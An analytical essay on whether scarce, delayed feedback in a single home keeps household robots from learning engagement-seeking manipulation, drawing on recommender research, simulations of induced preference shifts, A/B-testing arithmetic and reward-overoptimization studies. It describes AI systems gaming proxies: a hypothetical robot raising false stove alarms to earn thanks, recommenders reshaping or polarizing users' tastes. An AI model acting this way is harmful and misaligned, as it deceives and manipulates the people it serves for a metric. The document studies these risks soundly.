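# Scarce and slow feedback as a brake on engagement-seeking manipulation by household robots

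## Why one household may teach a robot too little to manipulate

Household robots do chores, hold conversations or give reminders, and some adjust their behaviour to the people they live with. To do that, they need a signal of how well they are doing. Operators of recommender systems, the programs that choose which video or post a person sees next, commonly use clicks and viewing time as that signal. A program that learns to increase these counts may find ways of influencing people that those people would object to, and a robot that learns from its users raises the same concern. But a robot that learns from a single household gets very little feedback, which may be too little for it to ever find such methods.

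A household robot might tidy the kitchen, chat with the woman who lives there and remind her to take her tablets. A few times a day she says "thank you" or "lovely", and now and then "stop fussing". At five such remarks a day, the robot collects about 1,800 in a year. Some come late, as when she finds the scissors in the wrong drawer on Thursday and grumbles about a job the robot did on Monday. Nobody tells the robot whether having it there has made her life better or worse.

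### The terms, in one home

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action from what it observes, and this rule changes when the system learns. This robot's policy might include speaking if it is past one o'clock and the tablet box is still shut.

Engagement means measured use or attention, such as time spent, return visits, gaze or clicks of approval. In this home it would cover the minutes the woman spends talking to the robot and the thanks she gives it. *User Experience Estimation in Human-Robot Interaction Via Multi-Instance Learning* (2025) describes systems that estimate engagement from gaze, posture and facial expression, and one project that used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to maximize engagement in tour-guide robots. It also notes that a person who holds eye contact may count as highly engaged while feeling uncomfortable or frustrated. According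 to *When Should Robots Intervene?* (2026), robots that adapted to people's engagement have sometimes failed to raise it and annoyed people instead.

A proxy is the measured quantity that designers train a system to raise in place of what people want. The woman wants a clean kitchen, company when she feels like it and her tablets on time. Her robot's designers cannot measure that, so suppose they use thanks minus complaints. The choice of proxy can change what a robot learns. In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) put a small talking robot in a Japanese shopping mall and let it learn how fast and how wordily to speak. They tested three proxies for success, each over 480 interactions. The first was a high rating from the visitor, the second was a conversation that closed with thanks or a farewell, and the third was a conversation of at least two turns.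 The robot came to favour different speaking styles under each proxy, although its hardware and the six styles it could choose from stayed the same.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes the measure hard. At first, more thanks and fewer complaints mean cleaner worktops. Later, the easiest way to cut complaints may be to drop the tablet reminders, which she dislikes. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested the law on small artificial decision problems in which they could compute both the true goal and the proxy. As they trained harder on the proxy, the true score first rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so the effect is common but far from certain. The drop was milder for short-sighted agents, which give little weight to later rewards.

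A trial in family homes gives an example of the gap between engagement and what a family wants. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) followed 40 autistic children aged five to nine who had already used a consumer robot. For eight weeks, some families kept the robot and others gave it up. The children who kept it became less anxious, but those who lost it improved more in social motivation, in understanding emotions and in empathy towards the people around them. The cause is unclear, because taking the robot away may also have changed how much parents played with their children, and the researchers had no logs of how anyone spent the time. The trial did not look for manipulation, but it does show that a designer who took heavy use of the robot as proof of social progress would have misread these families.

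Manipulation is influence that raises the proxy by means the person would not endorse if they understood them. Suppose the robot says that the stove may still be on. The woman gets up, finds it off and thanks the robot. If the robot says this because it brings thanks, and the stove was never on, that is manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts competing definitions of the word by four elements: an incentive to influence the person, an intent to do so, covertness and harm. The robot has an incentive to raise the false alarm, and its influence is covert. Intent is harder to establish, since Carroll and colleagues find no consensus on how to measure it in a machine, but the alarm worries the woman needlessly either way. The tablet reminders are persuasion, because she knows what they are for and puts up with them.

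Optimization pressure is how far training or search moves a system's behaviour toward whatever scores highest on the proxy. A robot that has shifted its reminders by ten minutes after a year of complaints has been under little optimization pressure. A prior is the knowledge and habits a model has from earlier training, before it enters this household. A robot with a language model starts with much general knowledge about what worries people.

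The brake is the claim that one household's feedback is too scarce and slow to create enough optimization pressure for a robot to find manipulative strategies. In terms of Goodhart's law, the robot would stay in the range where more thanks still means a better-run home.

### Four steps to a manipulative habit

The false alarm can become a habit only if four conditions are met. First, it must score higher on the proxy, thanks minus complaints, than silence or a true remark would. Second, the robot must try it, by accident or because its prior makes such a remark likely. Third, the thanks must arrive in a form that lets the learner attribute them to the alarm and not to the clean floor. Fourth, this must happen often enough to change the policy.

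A formula from the training of language models covers most of this in one line. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an account of how one developer trained a large model, describes how a behaviour spreads or dies out during reinforcement learning:

dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

Here π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and L is the log-odds of that share, the logarithm of π/(1 − π). The behaviour's advantage, g, is how many standard deviations its scores lie above those of the alternatives. κη is a constant of the training recipe, and t counts batches of training. A behaviour becomes more common if g is positive, becomes less common if g is negative, and stays about as common if g is near zero. After fitting the constant on a single run, Reflection AI could predict whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions.

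The factor π(1 − π) causes most of the slowdown. It equals 0.25 for a behaviour that appears in half of all attempts and about 0.01 for one that appears once in a hundred, so at the same advantage the rare behaviour's log-odds rise some 25 times more slowly. Halving a small starting share also roughly doubles the time before the behaviour becomes common, and a behaviour the system never tries never spreads. Reflection AI had this problem with a behaviour it wanted. Its model rarely admitted to not knowing an answer, which left reinforcement learning with almost nothing to reward, so the developers first trained the model on examples of declining to answer.

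By this formula, a robot that has one evening conversation a day and raises a false alarm in one out of a hundred makes three or four trials a year. The Beam model made more than 100 million attempts, over all its tasks, in four weeks. Its trainers could also score several attempts at the same task side by side, which is impossible in a home. The robot can't repeat an evening under the same conditions, and the woman's reply depends on how she slept and what was on television.

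This is stronger evidence that a robot would learn manipulation slowly than that it would be safe. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post by the research group Geodesic, simulates how a model's starting point affects later training. In one simulation, a learner can solve a task honestly, which works 80% of the time, or use a trick that always collects the reward. When both start out equally likely, the learner settles on the trick. When the trick starts out rare, the learner settles on honest work first, but with enough further training it drifts to the trick anyway, because the trick still earns more reward. So in this model, a low starting probability only delays the trick. For a robot that learns from three or four trials a year, the delay could well exceed its working life.

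In the same simulations, however, Geodesic also let the learner take large steps from small samples. Some runs then found the trick early by chance, from starting points that looked safe on average, and kept using it. A home robot has to learn from small samples. If its makers also want it to adapt within days, they will give each remark a lot of weight, and one well-received false alarm could then shift its behaviour noticeably. Scarce feedback therefore works as a brake on manipulation only if the learner is also cautious.

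### Few observations and late ones

Scarce feedback and slow feedback hinder manipulation in different ways. With few observations, the robot tries fewer things and sees each success repeated less often. When observations come late, the robot has trouble noticing which of its actions caused them. By the time the woman complains about the scissors, it has done two hundred other things that could have caused the complaint. Learning from more homes would fix the scarcity but help less with the delay, because a change that takes six months to show in one home takes six months to show in all of them.

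Delay also guards against only some kinds of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues observe that a recommender cannot addict anyone in a single step, though a capable one that optimizes over many steps could try. Slowly making the woman dependent on the robot's company would be a strategy of this kind, and the reward would arrive long after the acts that produced it. The false stove alarm brings thanks within a minute, so scarcity of feedback is the only obstacle to it.

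How scarce feedback is depends in turn on what the designers count as feedback. Spoken thanks are rare, but a robot with a camera could log thousands of readings of eye contact a day. These readings are less informative than their number suggests, because a hundred glances during one conversation all come from one trial of one remark. Even so, a robot that scores exchanges by gaze gets a prompt result from every one, including the many in which the woman says nothing about how it did.

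Scarce feedback slows the learning of useful habits along with harmful ones, so it is a worthwhile brake on manipulation if manipulation is harder to learn than helping. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a similar argument to question the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that recommenders already reshape what people want. It argues that changing people is hard, so noise would swamp any gain from doing so, as would the easier gain from showing people what they already like. The point about easier gains seems plausible to me for a kitchen robot too. If the robot still leaves crumbs on the worktop, wiping them up is an easier way to earn more thanks than manipulating the household. The argument weakens as the robot gets good at its job and the easy gains run out.

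Few authors have argued at length that scarce, slow feedback makes household robots less likely to learn manipulation. Carroll and colleagues come closest, remarking that a system may fail to pursue an incentive to influence people because of limited data or insufficient training. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) likewise distinguishes between incentives that training reveals to a learner and incentives that the learner pursues. Neither gives a figure for how little data would keep a system from pursuing such an incentive, so the evidence has to come from cases in which recommenders, robots and chatbots did learn from people.

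### Where else the pressure can come from

The household's own feedback is one of three sources of optimization pressure, and the brake acts on that one alone.

A robot can also learn from other people's feedback through pooling, which means training one model on feedback from many households or users. If each of 10,000 robots raises the false alarm three or four times a year, the shared model gets about 36,000 trials a year, and the woman's own robot may learn to use the alarm although she has hardly ever rewarded it. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) analyses an economic version. Before a new customer has bought anything, an online platform can tell from the behaviour of similar customers which poor products will look good to her. If those products keep looking good for long enough, the platform's extra knowledge leaves her worse off. The result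 assumes that customers do not realize what the platform can infer.

The remaining source of manipulation is earlier training. Novels and internet text contain plenty of it, and Carroll and colleagues note that language models can pick it up by imitation, without any user feedback. Habits learned in one kind of training can also carry over to other settings. Reflection AI trained its model on tasks that required questioning a simulated user, then found it asking needless questions in ordinary conversation until the developers added a penalty. Needless questions are a mild fault, but in a talking robot they would lengthen conversations, and so raise engagement, from the first day in the home.

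*Reimagining Social Robots as Recommender Systems* (Huang, Doğan and Gunes, 2026) proposes building recommender methods into robots through add-on modules that profile each user, rank the robot's possible actions for that user, and address privacy, bias and fairness. One of the design's main tools is collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's reactions from those of everyone in the system. It gives each user and each action a list of numbers and adjusts the lists until their products match the recorded feedback. Most of what the model learns about an action therefore comes from other homes, and it needs a new household's feedback mainly to work out which known users that household resembles.

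Huang and colleagues point out that a recommender shows a ranked list and sees what the person picks, whereas a robot usually carries out only its top choice and gets feedback only on that. For users with little history, they suggest transferring what a model learned elsewhere, reasoning with a language model, interviewing the user, and careful trial and error as feedback builds up. Their examples include companion robots, and for turn-taking they suggest ranking rules on when to wait and when to interrupt to sustain engagement. To protect privacy, they recommend federated learning, in which each robot keeps its raw data at home and sends only model updates to a shared model. This would keep the woman's conversations in her home but still pool what 10,000 robots had learned about getting thanked.

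## Recommenders trained on millions of users

A recommender can learn very little from a single YouTube viewer, because the site has millions of videos and most people have seen only a small fraction of them and rated fewer still. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, describe a recommender that Google ran on YouTube, and they list this scarcity among their main difficulties. They dealt with it by training one model on all users' logged behaviour, mostly clicks and watch time. Although the system is now dated, it is a good comparison for the kitchen robot because Google published both how it worked and how much it increased viewing.

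### One policy for everyone

Like collaborative filtering, the YouTube model matches lists of numbers, one for the viewer (s) and one for each video (v). It computes s from the viewer's history, and the better the match, the likelier it is to recommend the video:

π(a | s) = exp(s · v_a) / Σ exp(s · v_a′)

Here a is a video, and the sum runs over all the videos on offer. Only s depends on the individual viewer. The rest of the formula is the same for everyone, as is the network that turns a history into s. If thousands of people stay up late after one kind of clip, the model will show more of that kind to the next person whose history resembles theirs.

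The training method, REINFORCE, is a standard one in reinforcement learning. For each logged recommendation, it changes the model's weights, θ, by a small step:

Δθ ∝ [π(a | s) / β(a | s)] · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

The last factor is the direction that makes the recommendation more likely, and R is the reward that followed it, so recommendations that led to a lot of viewing become more common. The ratio in brackets corrects for the fact that most logs come from older versions of the model or from other recommenders on the site. β is the estimated probability that those systems would pick the video, so a video they rarely showed gets extra weight when it does well.

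Chen and colleagues tested the correction on ten imaginary items worth one to ten points, using logs from a system that showed the worst items most often. The new policy found the ten-point item with the correction but favoured middling items without it. The correction therefore makes rarity much less of a barrier to learning a strategy on a large platform. A strategy that older systems used once in ten thousand recommendations still appears in the logs many times a day, and the next policy can learn it from them. The kitchen robot will hold fewer than ten thousand evening conversations in its working life, so a strategy that rare may never appear in its logs.

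Even with YouTube's data, Google's recommender could learn to favor videos that had done well by chance. One good evening could give an enormous weight to a video that older systems had almost never shown, so Google capped the weight at about 20. The researchers warned that without a tight cap the policy might overfit to a few such recommendations, and when they raised the cap to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%.

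The reward R covered only the next 4 to 10 hours, so the policy could be rewarded for a video that started a long evening of viewing, but not for a change of taste that increased viewing only a month later. The policy also had limited control over what viewers saw, because it was one of many programs that nominated videos and a separate model ranked the nominations.

### Choosing designs by experiment

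Google tested changes to the model in A/B tests, which assign users at random to the old or the new version so that engineers can keep the better one. In one test, the model sometimes sampled from plausible videos instead of always showing the top-ranked ones, and then learned from the results. Only 5% of users got this version. Viewing time rose by 0.07%, or about two and a half seconds per hour, and the test was large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the gain. A later change accounted for YouTube showing a whole page of videos at once and raised viewing time by 0.85%, or about half a minute per hour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that these gains can't be added together, because each improved system became the baseline for the next test.

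Engineers who keep the winning version from every test are also optimizing the recommender, in a slower loop around training. If they choose versions by how many users are still active weeks later, they can end up with strategies that a ten-hour reward would never have reinforced. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* explored a similar possibility in artificial learners.

The YouTube tests also show how much interpretation a proxy requires. The correction for old data left viewing time unchanged but raised the number of videos watched by 0.53%, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that people were enjoying the site more. The change for whole pages raised viewing time but lowered the number of videos watched by 0.16%, and they took that as an improvement too. They may have been right both times, but they do not report asking any viewers.

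Researchers are still developing the method. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on Chen and colleagues' approach for a learner that can't experiment on users and must learn from an earlier policy's logs. The pools of users have also become very large. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, counted 3.64 billion people a day on its apps in September 2026. BestMediaInfo's *Meta Q3 ad revenue jumps 26 per cent as AI lifts engagement* (2025) reports that a year earlier Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that AI recommendations were lifting engagement, with time spent up 5% on Facebook and 10% on Threads. He also described a plan to merge the recommenders for Facebook, Instagram and advertising into a single system that would make trillions of recommendations a day. Meta has also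 begun to add language models. TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* reports that an Instagram pilot used them to identify users' preferences and raised one measure of response to advertising by 1%.

### One word in a thousand

Experiments on this scale can detect influences that no user would notice. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, altered what 689,003 Facebook users saw in their News Feed for one week in January 2012. For one group, Facebook hid a share of friends' posts that contained positive words, and for another, a share of those that contained negative words. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. Each group had its own control group, for which Facebook hid a similar proportion of posts at random. Software then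 counted the emotional words in the users' own posts, which totalled more than 122 million words.

People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand words, and people who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.7 fewer negative words per thousand. The effect size (the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual results) was 0.02 in both cases. The opposite effects, more negative words in the first group and more positive words in the second, were smaller still. The paper gives 0.001 for the smallest, although its test statistic implies a figure closer to 0.01. An effect of 0.02 was easy to distinguish from chance with about 155,000 people in each group, but would not have been detectable with a few thousand.

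It is less certain that anyone's mood changed, since people may match their friends' tone without feeling any different. The researchers also chose which posts to hide, so no algorithm had discovered this influence. But the study also found that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words overall, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer. A recommender rewarded for posting activity would therefore have an incentive to keep emotional posts in the feed, regardless of their effect on readers.

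Facebook relied on its general terms of use and did not ask these users for specific consent. The journal's editor, Verma, later wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the data collection may not have fully respected the principles of getting informed consent and letting people opt out.

### Simulations in which changing people pays

Facebook's researchers made a change and measured its effect. A recommender that learned to manipulate users would have to find such a change by itself and keep using it because doing so was rewarded. Two groups have built simulated users to test whether this can happen.

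In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues represent each simulated user's taste as a direction on a circle. All the users start near 130 degrees. They tend to pick items that match their taste, which drifts toward whatever they expect the recommender to keep showing them. The researchers made users more predictable when their taste is near 80 degrees, and much more predictable near 270. Predictable users are easier to please, so a recommender can gain by shifting users' tastes toward those two directions.

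They compared a myopic recommender, which maximized engagement with the next choice only, with a long-horizon one, which maximized total engagement over many choices. A third recommender also had a long horizon but was penalized for changing users' tastes. The table scores the items users chose by their tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if a recommender had shown them items at random.

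| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Tastes under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Looking ahead raised engagement by 31% because the recommender changed users' tastes so that they liked what it showed them. Judged by their original tastes, the same items had no value. The myopic recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, though less far, so a system can change people without gaining anything from the change. The penalty prevented most of the damage but reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30%, a large enough loss for a company to notice.

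In another experiment, Carroll and colleagues trained a model of their simulated users on 7,500 logged histories of ten choices each, then trained a long-horizon recommender entirely inside that model. On the original simulated users, this recommender scored 6.40 on engagement, still better than the myopic version, and also pulled their tastes far from where they started. So 75,000 logged choices were enough to learn the manipulation without any trial and error on the users themselves. The kitchen robot, at 1,800 remarks a year, would need about forty years to collect that many, while a system that makes trillions of recommendations a day would need less than a second.

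Carroll and colleagues expect real users to be harder to learn, requiring more data and more varied data, because their preferences also depend on beliefs about the world. They also say they chose a set-up that would show the incentive to manipulate, and that not every real setting will have this property.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses a simpler simulation, in which a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source. Its only inputs are how often it has recommended each source and how often the user clicked. There are five kinds of user, from strong left to strong right, each with a starting probability of clicking on each source. Manipulation is possible because an article from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on articles from their own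 side later. This rule simplifies a finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

The researchers trained the recommender with Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action and, in a world this small, provably converges on the best policy. With a left-wing user, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's politics. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, although the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, and the user, now more partisan, clicked on them. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use the strategy on centrists, because nothing it showed them changed their later clicks. It also used the strategy on kinds of users that were absent from its training.

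Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first ten articles, then stuck with whichever source had earned the most clicks. It collected about as much reward. They find this more worrying, because the learner returned to the manipulative policy in every retraining although a harmless one would have done nearly as well. The result also gives some support to the sceptics. If manipulation earns only slightly more reward than ordinary good service, a learner needs an enormous amount of practice to tell the two apart. That practice is easy to provide in a simulation. On a real platform, learning is harder because users also change for their own reasons, which Kasirzadeh and Evans list among the things their simulation left out. Sparr's *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) extended the idea to recommenders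 whose designers reward manipulation on purpose, but he also says that his thesis does not prove that this happens today.

### What an audit found on Twitter

Evidence from real platforms shows what recommenders amplify more clearly than what they have learned to do to people. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023. At about that time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then judged both sets, mixed together in random order.

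The ranked tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations, and left readers angrier, by 0.27. They also contained more hostility toward the reader's political opponents and made readers think worse of those opponents. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the ranked tweets very slightly higher overall (by 0.06), but for political tweets they preferred the chronological list (by 0.18). Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so for political tweets at least, the proxy conflicted with what users said they wanted.

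When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by users' stated preferences, anger and hostility fell. But this method had its own problem, because the drop came mostly from showing users fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility toward their own side.

All of this can happen without the system having learned to change anybody. Kasirzadeh and Evans propose a test for such learning, which asks whether the policy would recommend something different if recommendations had no effect on what people later want. Their own recommender would, because it showed left-wing users right-wing articles only because this made them more partisan. A system that ranks each tweet by its likely engagement would recommend the same tweets either way, since it selects angry tweets because people already respond to them.

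Other evidence favours the sceptics. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that changed users' ranking and found no significant effect on how hostile they felt toward political opponents, measured between two weeks and three months later. Studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extremist channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had blamed its recommendations. These results don't rule out slower effects. If the ranking rewards angry posts, writers may learn to produce more of them, and an experiment that changes the feed for only some users would miss this change, because all users read posts by the same writers. In August 2026 Meta announced an agreement to pay up to about $18.59 billion to resolve litigation by 52 attorneys general over teenagers' mental health, but the settlement does not establish what Meta's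 recommenders had learned.

The evidence that recommenders have learned to reshape what people want comes mainly from simulations. There is stronger evidence that they exploit reactions people already have, which may also be more relevant to a home robot. The false stove alarm works without changing what the woman wants, because she already worries about fire, much as an angry tweet works because people are already inclined to answer it. A system can learn either tactic without a long planning horizon or a model of how people change. Whether it also needs millions of users depends on how large the effect on the proxy is. A sample of 806 was enough for Milli and colleagues to measure how much angrier the selected tweets were, but they did not measure how much extra engagement an angry tweet gets, which determines how many observations a learner would need.

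## How much a learner can find out from one household

The number of observations a learner needs depends on how much a strategy changes the proxy. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many observations. Companies use a formula for this to plan their A/B tests, and it also applies to a single household.

### Telling two strategies apart

Suppose the kitchen robot has two ways to open a conversation, a plain remark and a false alarm about the stove. It picks one at random each time and records whether the woman thanks it. Assume it gets ten usable signals a day, a generous figure since she makes only about five spoken remarks.

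After n tries of one opening, the robot's estimate of the average score is typically off by σ/√n, where σ is the spread of single results. The difference between the two averages is typically off by σ√(2/n). Engineers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and they want an 80% chance of catching a real one. For that, the true difference, δ, has to be about 2.8 times the typical error: 1.96 times to stand out from chance, and another 0.84 so that it still stands out in four tests out of five. Setting δ = 2.8σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

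n ≈ 16σ²/δ² = 16/d²

observations of each strategy, where d = δ/σ is the effect size. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, call this a widely adopted rule of thumb. For an effect of 0.2 it gives 16/0.04 = 400 observations of each opening, or 800 in all, which the robot collects in 80 days.

| Effect size | Example: share of openings that earn thanks | Observations per strategy | One home | A million users |
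|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% against 75% | 64 | 13 days | about a second |
| 0.2 | 50% against 60% | 400 | 80 days | 7 seconds |
| 0.02 | 50% against 51% | 40,000 | 22 years | 12 minutes |

The last column assumes that each user also gives ten signals a day. Facebook's researchers measured an effect of 0.02 when they hid emotional posts. A large platform could detect an effect that weak within a morning, but the kitchen robot would wear out before it could. *Monte Carlo Power Analysis for Small-System A/B Trials* (2026) reaches similar numbers by simulating the readers of a newsletter. Detecting an odds ratio of 1.5, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 60%, takes 300 to 400 readers per condition, and detecting an odds ratio of 1.3 takes 750 to 800.

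A cleverer learner can save some of this time. It can look at the results as they come in and stop as soon as they are clear. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, proved how much such tactics can save. Take two strategies with equally noisy, normally distributed results, and a learner that picks the better one with probability 1 − ε, however small the gap. On average it needs at least

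(8/d²) · log(1/(2.4ε))

signals in total, where log is the natural logarithm. With ε at 5% this comes to 17/d², about half of the 32/d² that the rule of thumb requires for both strategies together. An effect of 0.02 would still take more than eleven years in one home. A sloppier learner that accepts a 20% risk of error needs at least four.

A robot could, though, adopt whichever opening has the higher average after a year, without waiting for any level of confidence. If the false alarm has an advantage of 0.02, this robot will settle on it in about 73% of homes, compared with half if it had no data. Scarce data makes its choice between the two openings close to random, so it will still often choose the false alarm.

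What protects the woman is that a false alarm is rarely one of two equal options. If the robot raises one in a share π of its openings, the total number of signals it needs is about

8 / (d² · π(1 − π))

which gives the rule of thumb again when π is one half. When π is one in a hundred, an effect of 0.5 takes about 320 days instead of 13, because nearly all the signals are about the plain remark, which the robot already understands. This is the same factor, π(1 − π), that slows rare behaviours in Reflection AI's formula.

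### Moods, habits and long lists of options

These figures understate how hard it is to learn from a real home. Zhou and colleagues warn that repeated signals from one person tend to resemble each other, so each adds less than a signal from somebody new. When they allowed for this, one test needed four weeks instead of the one week given by the ordinary formula. In a single home, signals from the same day resemble each other because the woman's mood affects them all. If the robot keeps to one style all day and her mood determines all ten responses, the ten signals count as one and the 80 days become 800. A robot that switches styles within the day avoids most of this problem, because a bad mood then lowers the average response to both styles.

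Moods also make single results vary more. If the spread doubles while the advantage of the false alarm stays the same, the effect size halves and the robot needs four times as long to detect it.

People also change over the months, so old observations go out of date. If changes in her health, her visitors or the season mean the robot can rely only on the last 90 days, it has 900 usable signals, 450 for each opening. The smallest effect it can reliably detect is then 4/√450, or about 0.19, even after ten years in the home.

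Engineers struggled with these problems for a harmless purpose when building a phone app called HeartSteps. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, designed it to learn when a suggestion to walk gets a person with mildly high blood pressure moving. Five times a day for 90 days, the app decides whether to send a suggestion, and its reward is the logarithm of the number of steps in the next half hour. That makes about 450 decisions per person, enough to detect an effect of roughly 0.27 if it sends a suggestion half the time. The step counts are noisy, partly because the wristband counts stray hand movements, and the app has little data on what else happens in a person's day.

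Habituation was a further obstacle, since in an earlier trial with 37 adults the suggestions became less effective the longer people had been in the study. The new version therefore keeps a running count of recent prompts, which shrinks by 5% at each decision, and takes it into account before sending another. A false stove alarm would probably become less effective too. If its effect falls from 0.5 to 0.25 after the woman has got up for nothing a few times, the robot needs 51 days of signals instead of 13, and the effect may shrink further while the robot is still collecting them.

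Liao and colleagues did not expect the app to learn fast enough from one person, so they gave it a simple model of when suggestions work and a prior based on the earlier participants, so that it started with a reasonable guess. The designers of a household robot would have the same reason to use knowledge gained elsewhere, even if they only wanted to time tablet reminders better.

So far the robot has had only two openings to compare. With a longer list, it has to use signals on every opening, including the bad ones. *Open Problem* (2016), a note on the theory of such searches, cites a result by Mannor and Tsitsiklis on how many signals are needed. For each inferior opening, take one divided by the square of its gap to the best. The number of signals grows at least as fast as the sum of these terms. Kaufmann and colleagues give a version with explicit constants. If a robot has 100 possible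 openings and the best one beats each of the others by an effect of 0.5, it needs at least 1,700 signals to find it with 95% confidence. Collecting that many takes nearly six months in one home, compared with a minimum of one week for two openings.

Testing a long list of tricks also produces false positives. If the robot tests 100 useless tricks against a plain remark at the 5% level, two or three will look better by luck, and the robot may keep using them.

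An outside observer can't easily tell whether a robot has learned something about its owner or whether an apparent pattern arose by chance. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, examined this problem in HeartSteps data from 91 users. For one user, the algorithm's estimate of the benefit of a suggestion stayed above zero after the first few days. This could mean that suggestions always helped that user, but it could also be chance, because the algorithm chooses partly at random and its choices determine what data it gets next. Ghosh and colleagues propose running the algorithm many times on simulated users who lack the pattern by construction, and counting how often an equally striking trend appears. Anyone who suspects that a household robot has learned to manipulate its owner would need a similar check.

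### Large effects show up early

The number of observations needed falls steeply as effects get stronger, so strong effects are easy to find. An effect of 1, twice that of the false alarm in the table, takes 16 observations per strategy, so the robot would detect it in three or four days. How much scarce feedback protects a household therefore depends on whether manipulation works mostly through many slight influences or a few powerful ones.

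Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, studied the same question for product improvements. If a few ideas bring most of the gains, a company does better to run many small tests, since even a small test will catch the big successes. The paper's 2018 draft, *A/B Testing*, gives figures from 1,466 tests on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, with an average of 19 million users each. The main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for. Most changes barely affected it. The middle half of the measured effects spanned only 0.036%, but the largest gain was 1.525%. At the average precision of these tests, about 55,000 users would have been enough to detect that gain.

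Azevedo and colleagues caution against extending these results to smaller or newer products, but they mention anecdotal evidence from Microsoft that a larger share of changes have detectable effects in products that have had less A/B testing. Household robots are very new, so they may still have strong ways of raising engagement left to discover, both honest and manipulative.

I find this the most worrying result of the detection arithmetic, because blunt tricks with large effects are easy to think of. The false stove alarm is one, and telling the woman that the robot will be lonely if she goes to bed might be another. However, a trick that the robot can learn in 13 days also leaves a clear trace in 13 days of logs. An inspector could find it if somebody thinks to compare the remarks about the stove with the robot's other remarks.

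### Measuring how far training moves a policy

A robot that runs on a language model can phrase a remark in countless ways instead of choosing from a fixed list of openings, and what it learns about one remark affects how it makes others. Developers often train such models on comparisons, in which a person sees two responses and picks the better one. They fit a reward model to these choices and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

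To measure how far this training has moved the policy, they use KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

Here π₀ is the starting policy, π is the trained one, and the sum runs over all possible responses y. The KL divergence is zero if training changed nothing, and it grows as the trained policy favours responses that the starting policy rarely gave. Suppose the kitchen robot starts out raising a false alarm in one opening out of a hundred. If training raises that to one in two, the divergence is 0.5 · log(50) + 0.5 · log(0.505), or about 1.6. If the robot ends up raising an alarm every time, the divergence is log(100), or about 4.6. Moving from an even choice between two harmless phrases to a 60–40 split gives a divergence of only 0.02.

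Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this measure to study Goodhart's law in language models. Human judgements were too expensive at the scale they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score. One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Its KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats when choosing among 1,000 responses.

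The gold score first rose with optimization and then fell. For best-of-n it followed the curve x(α − βx), which peaks at x = α/(2β). Here x is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, later found the same rise and fall in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

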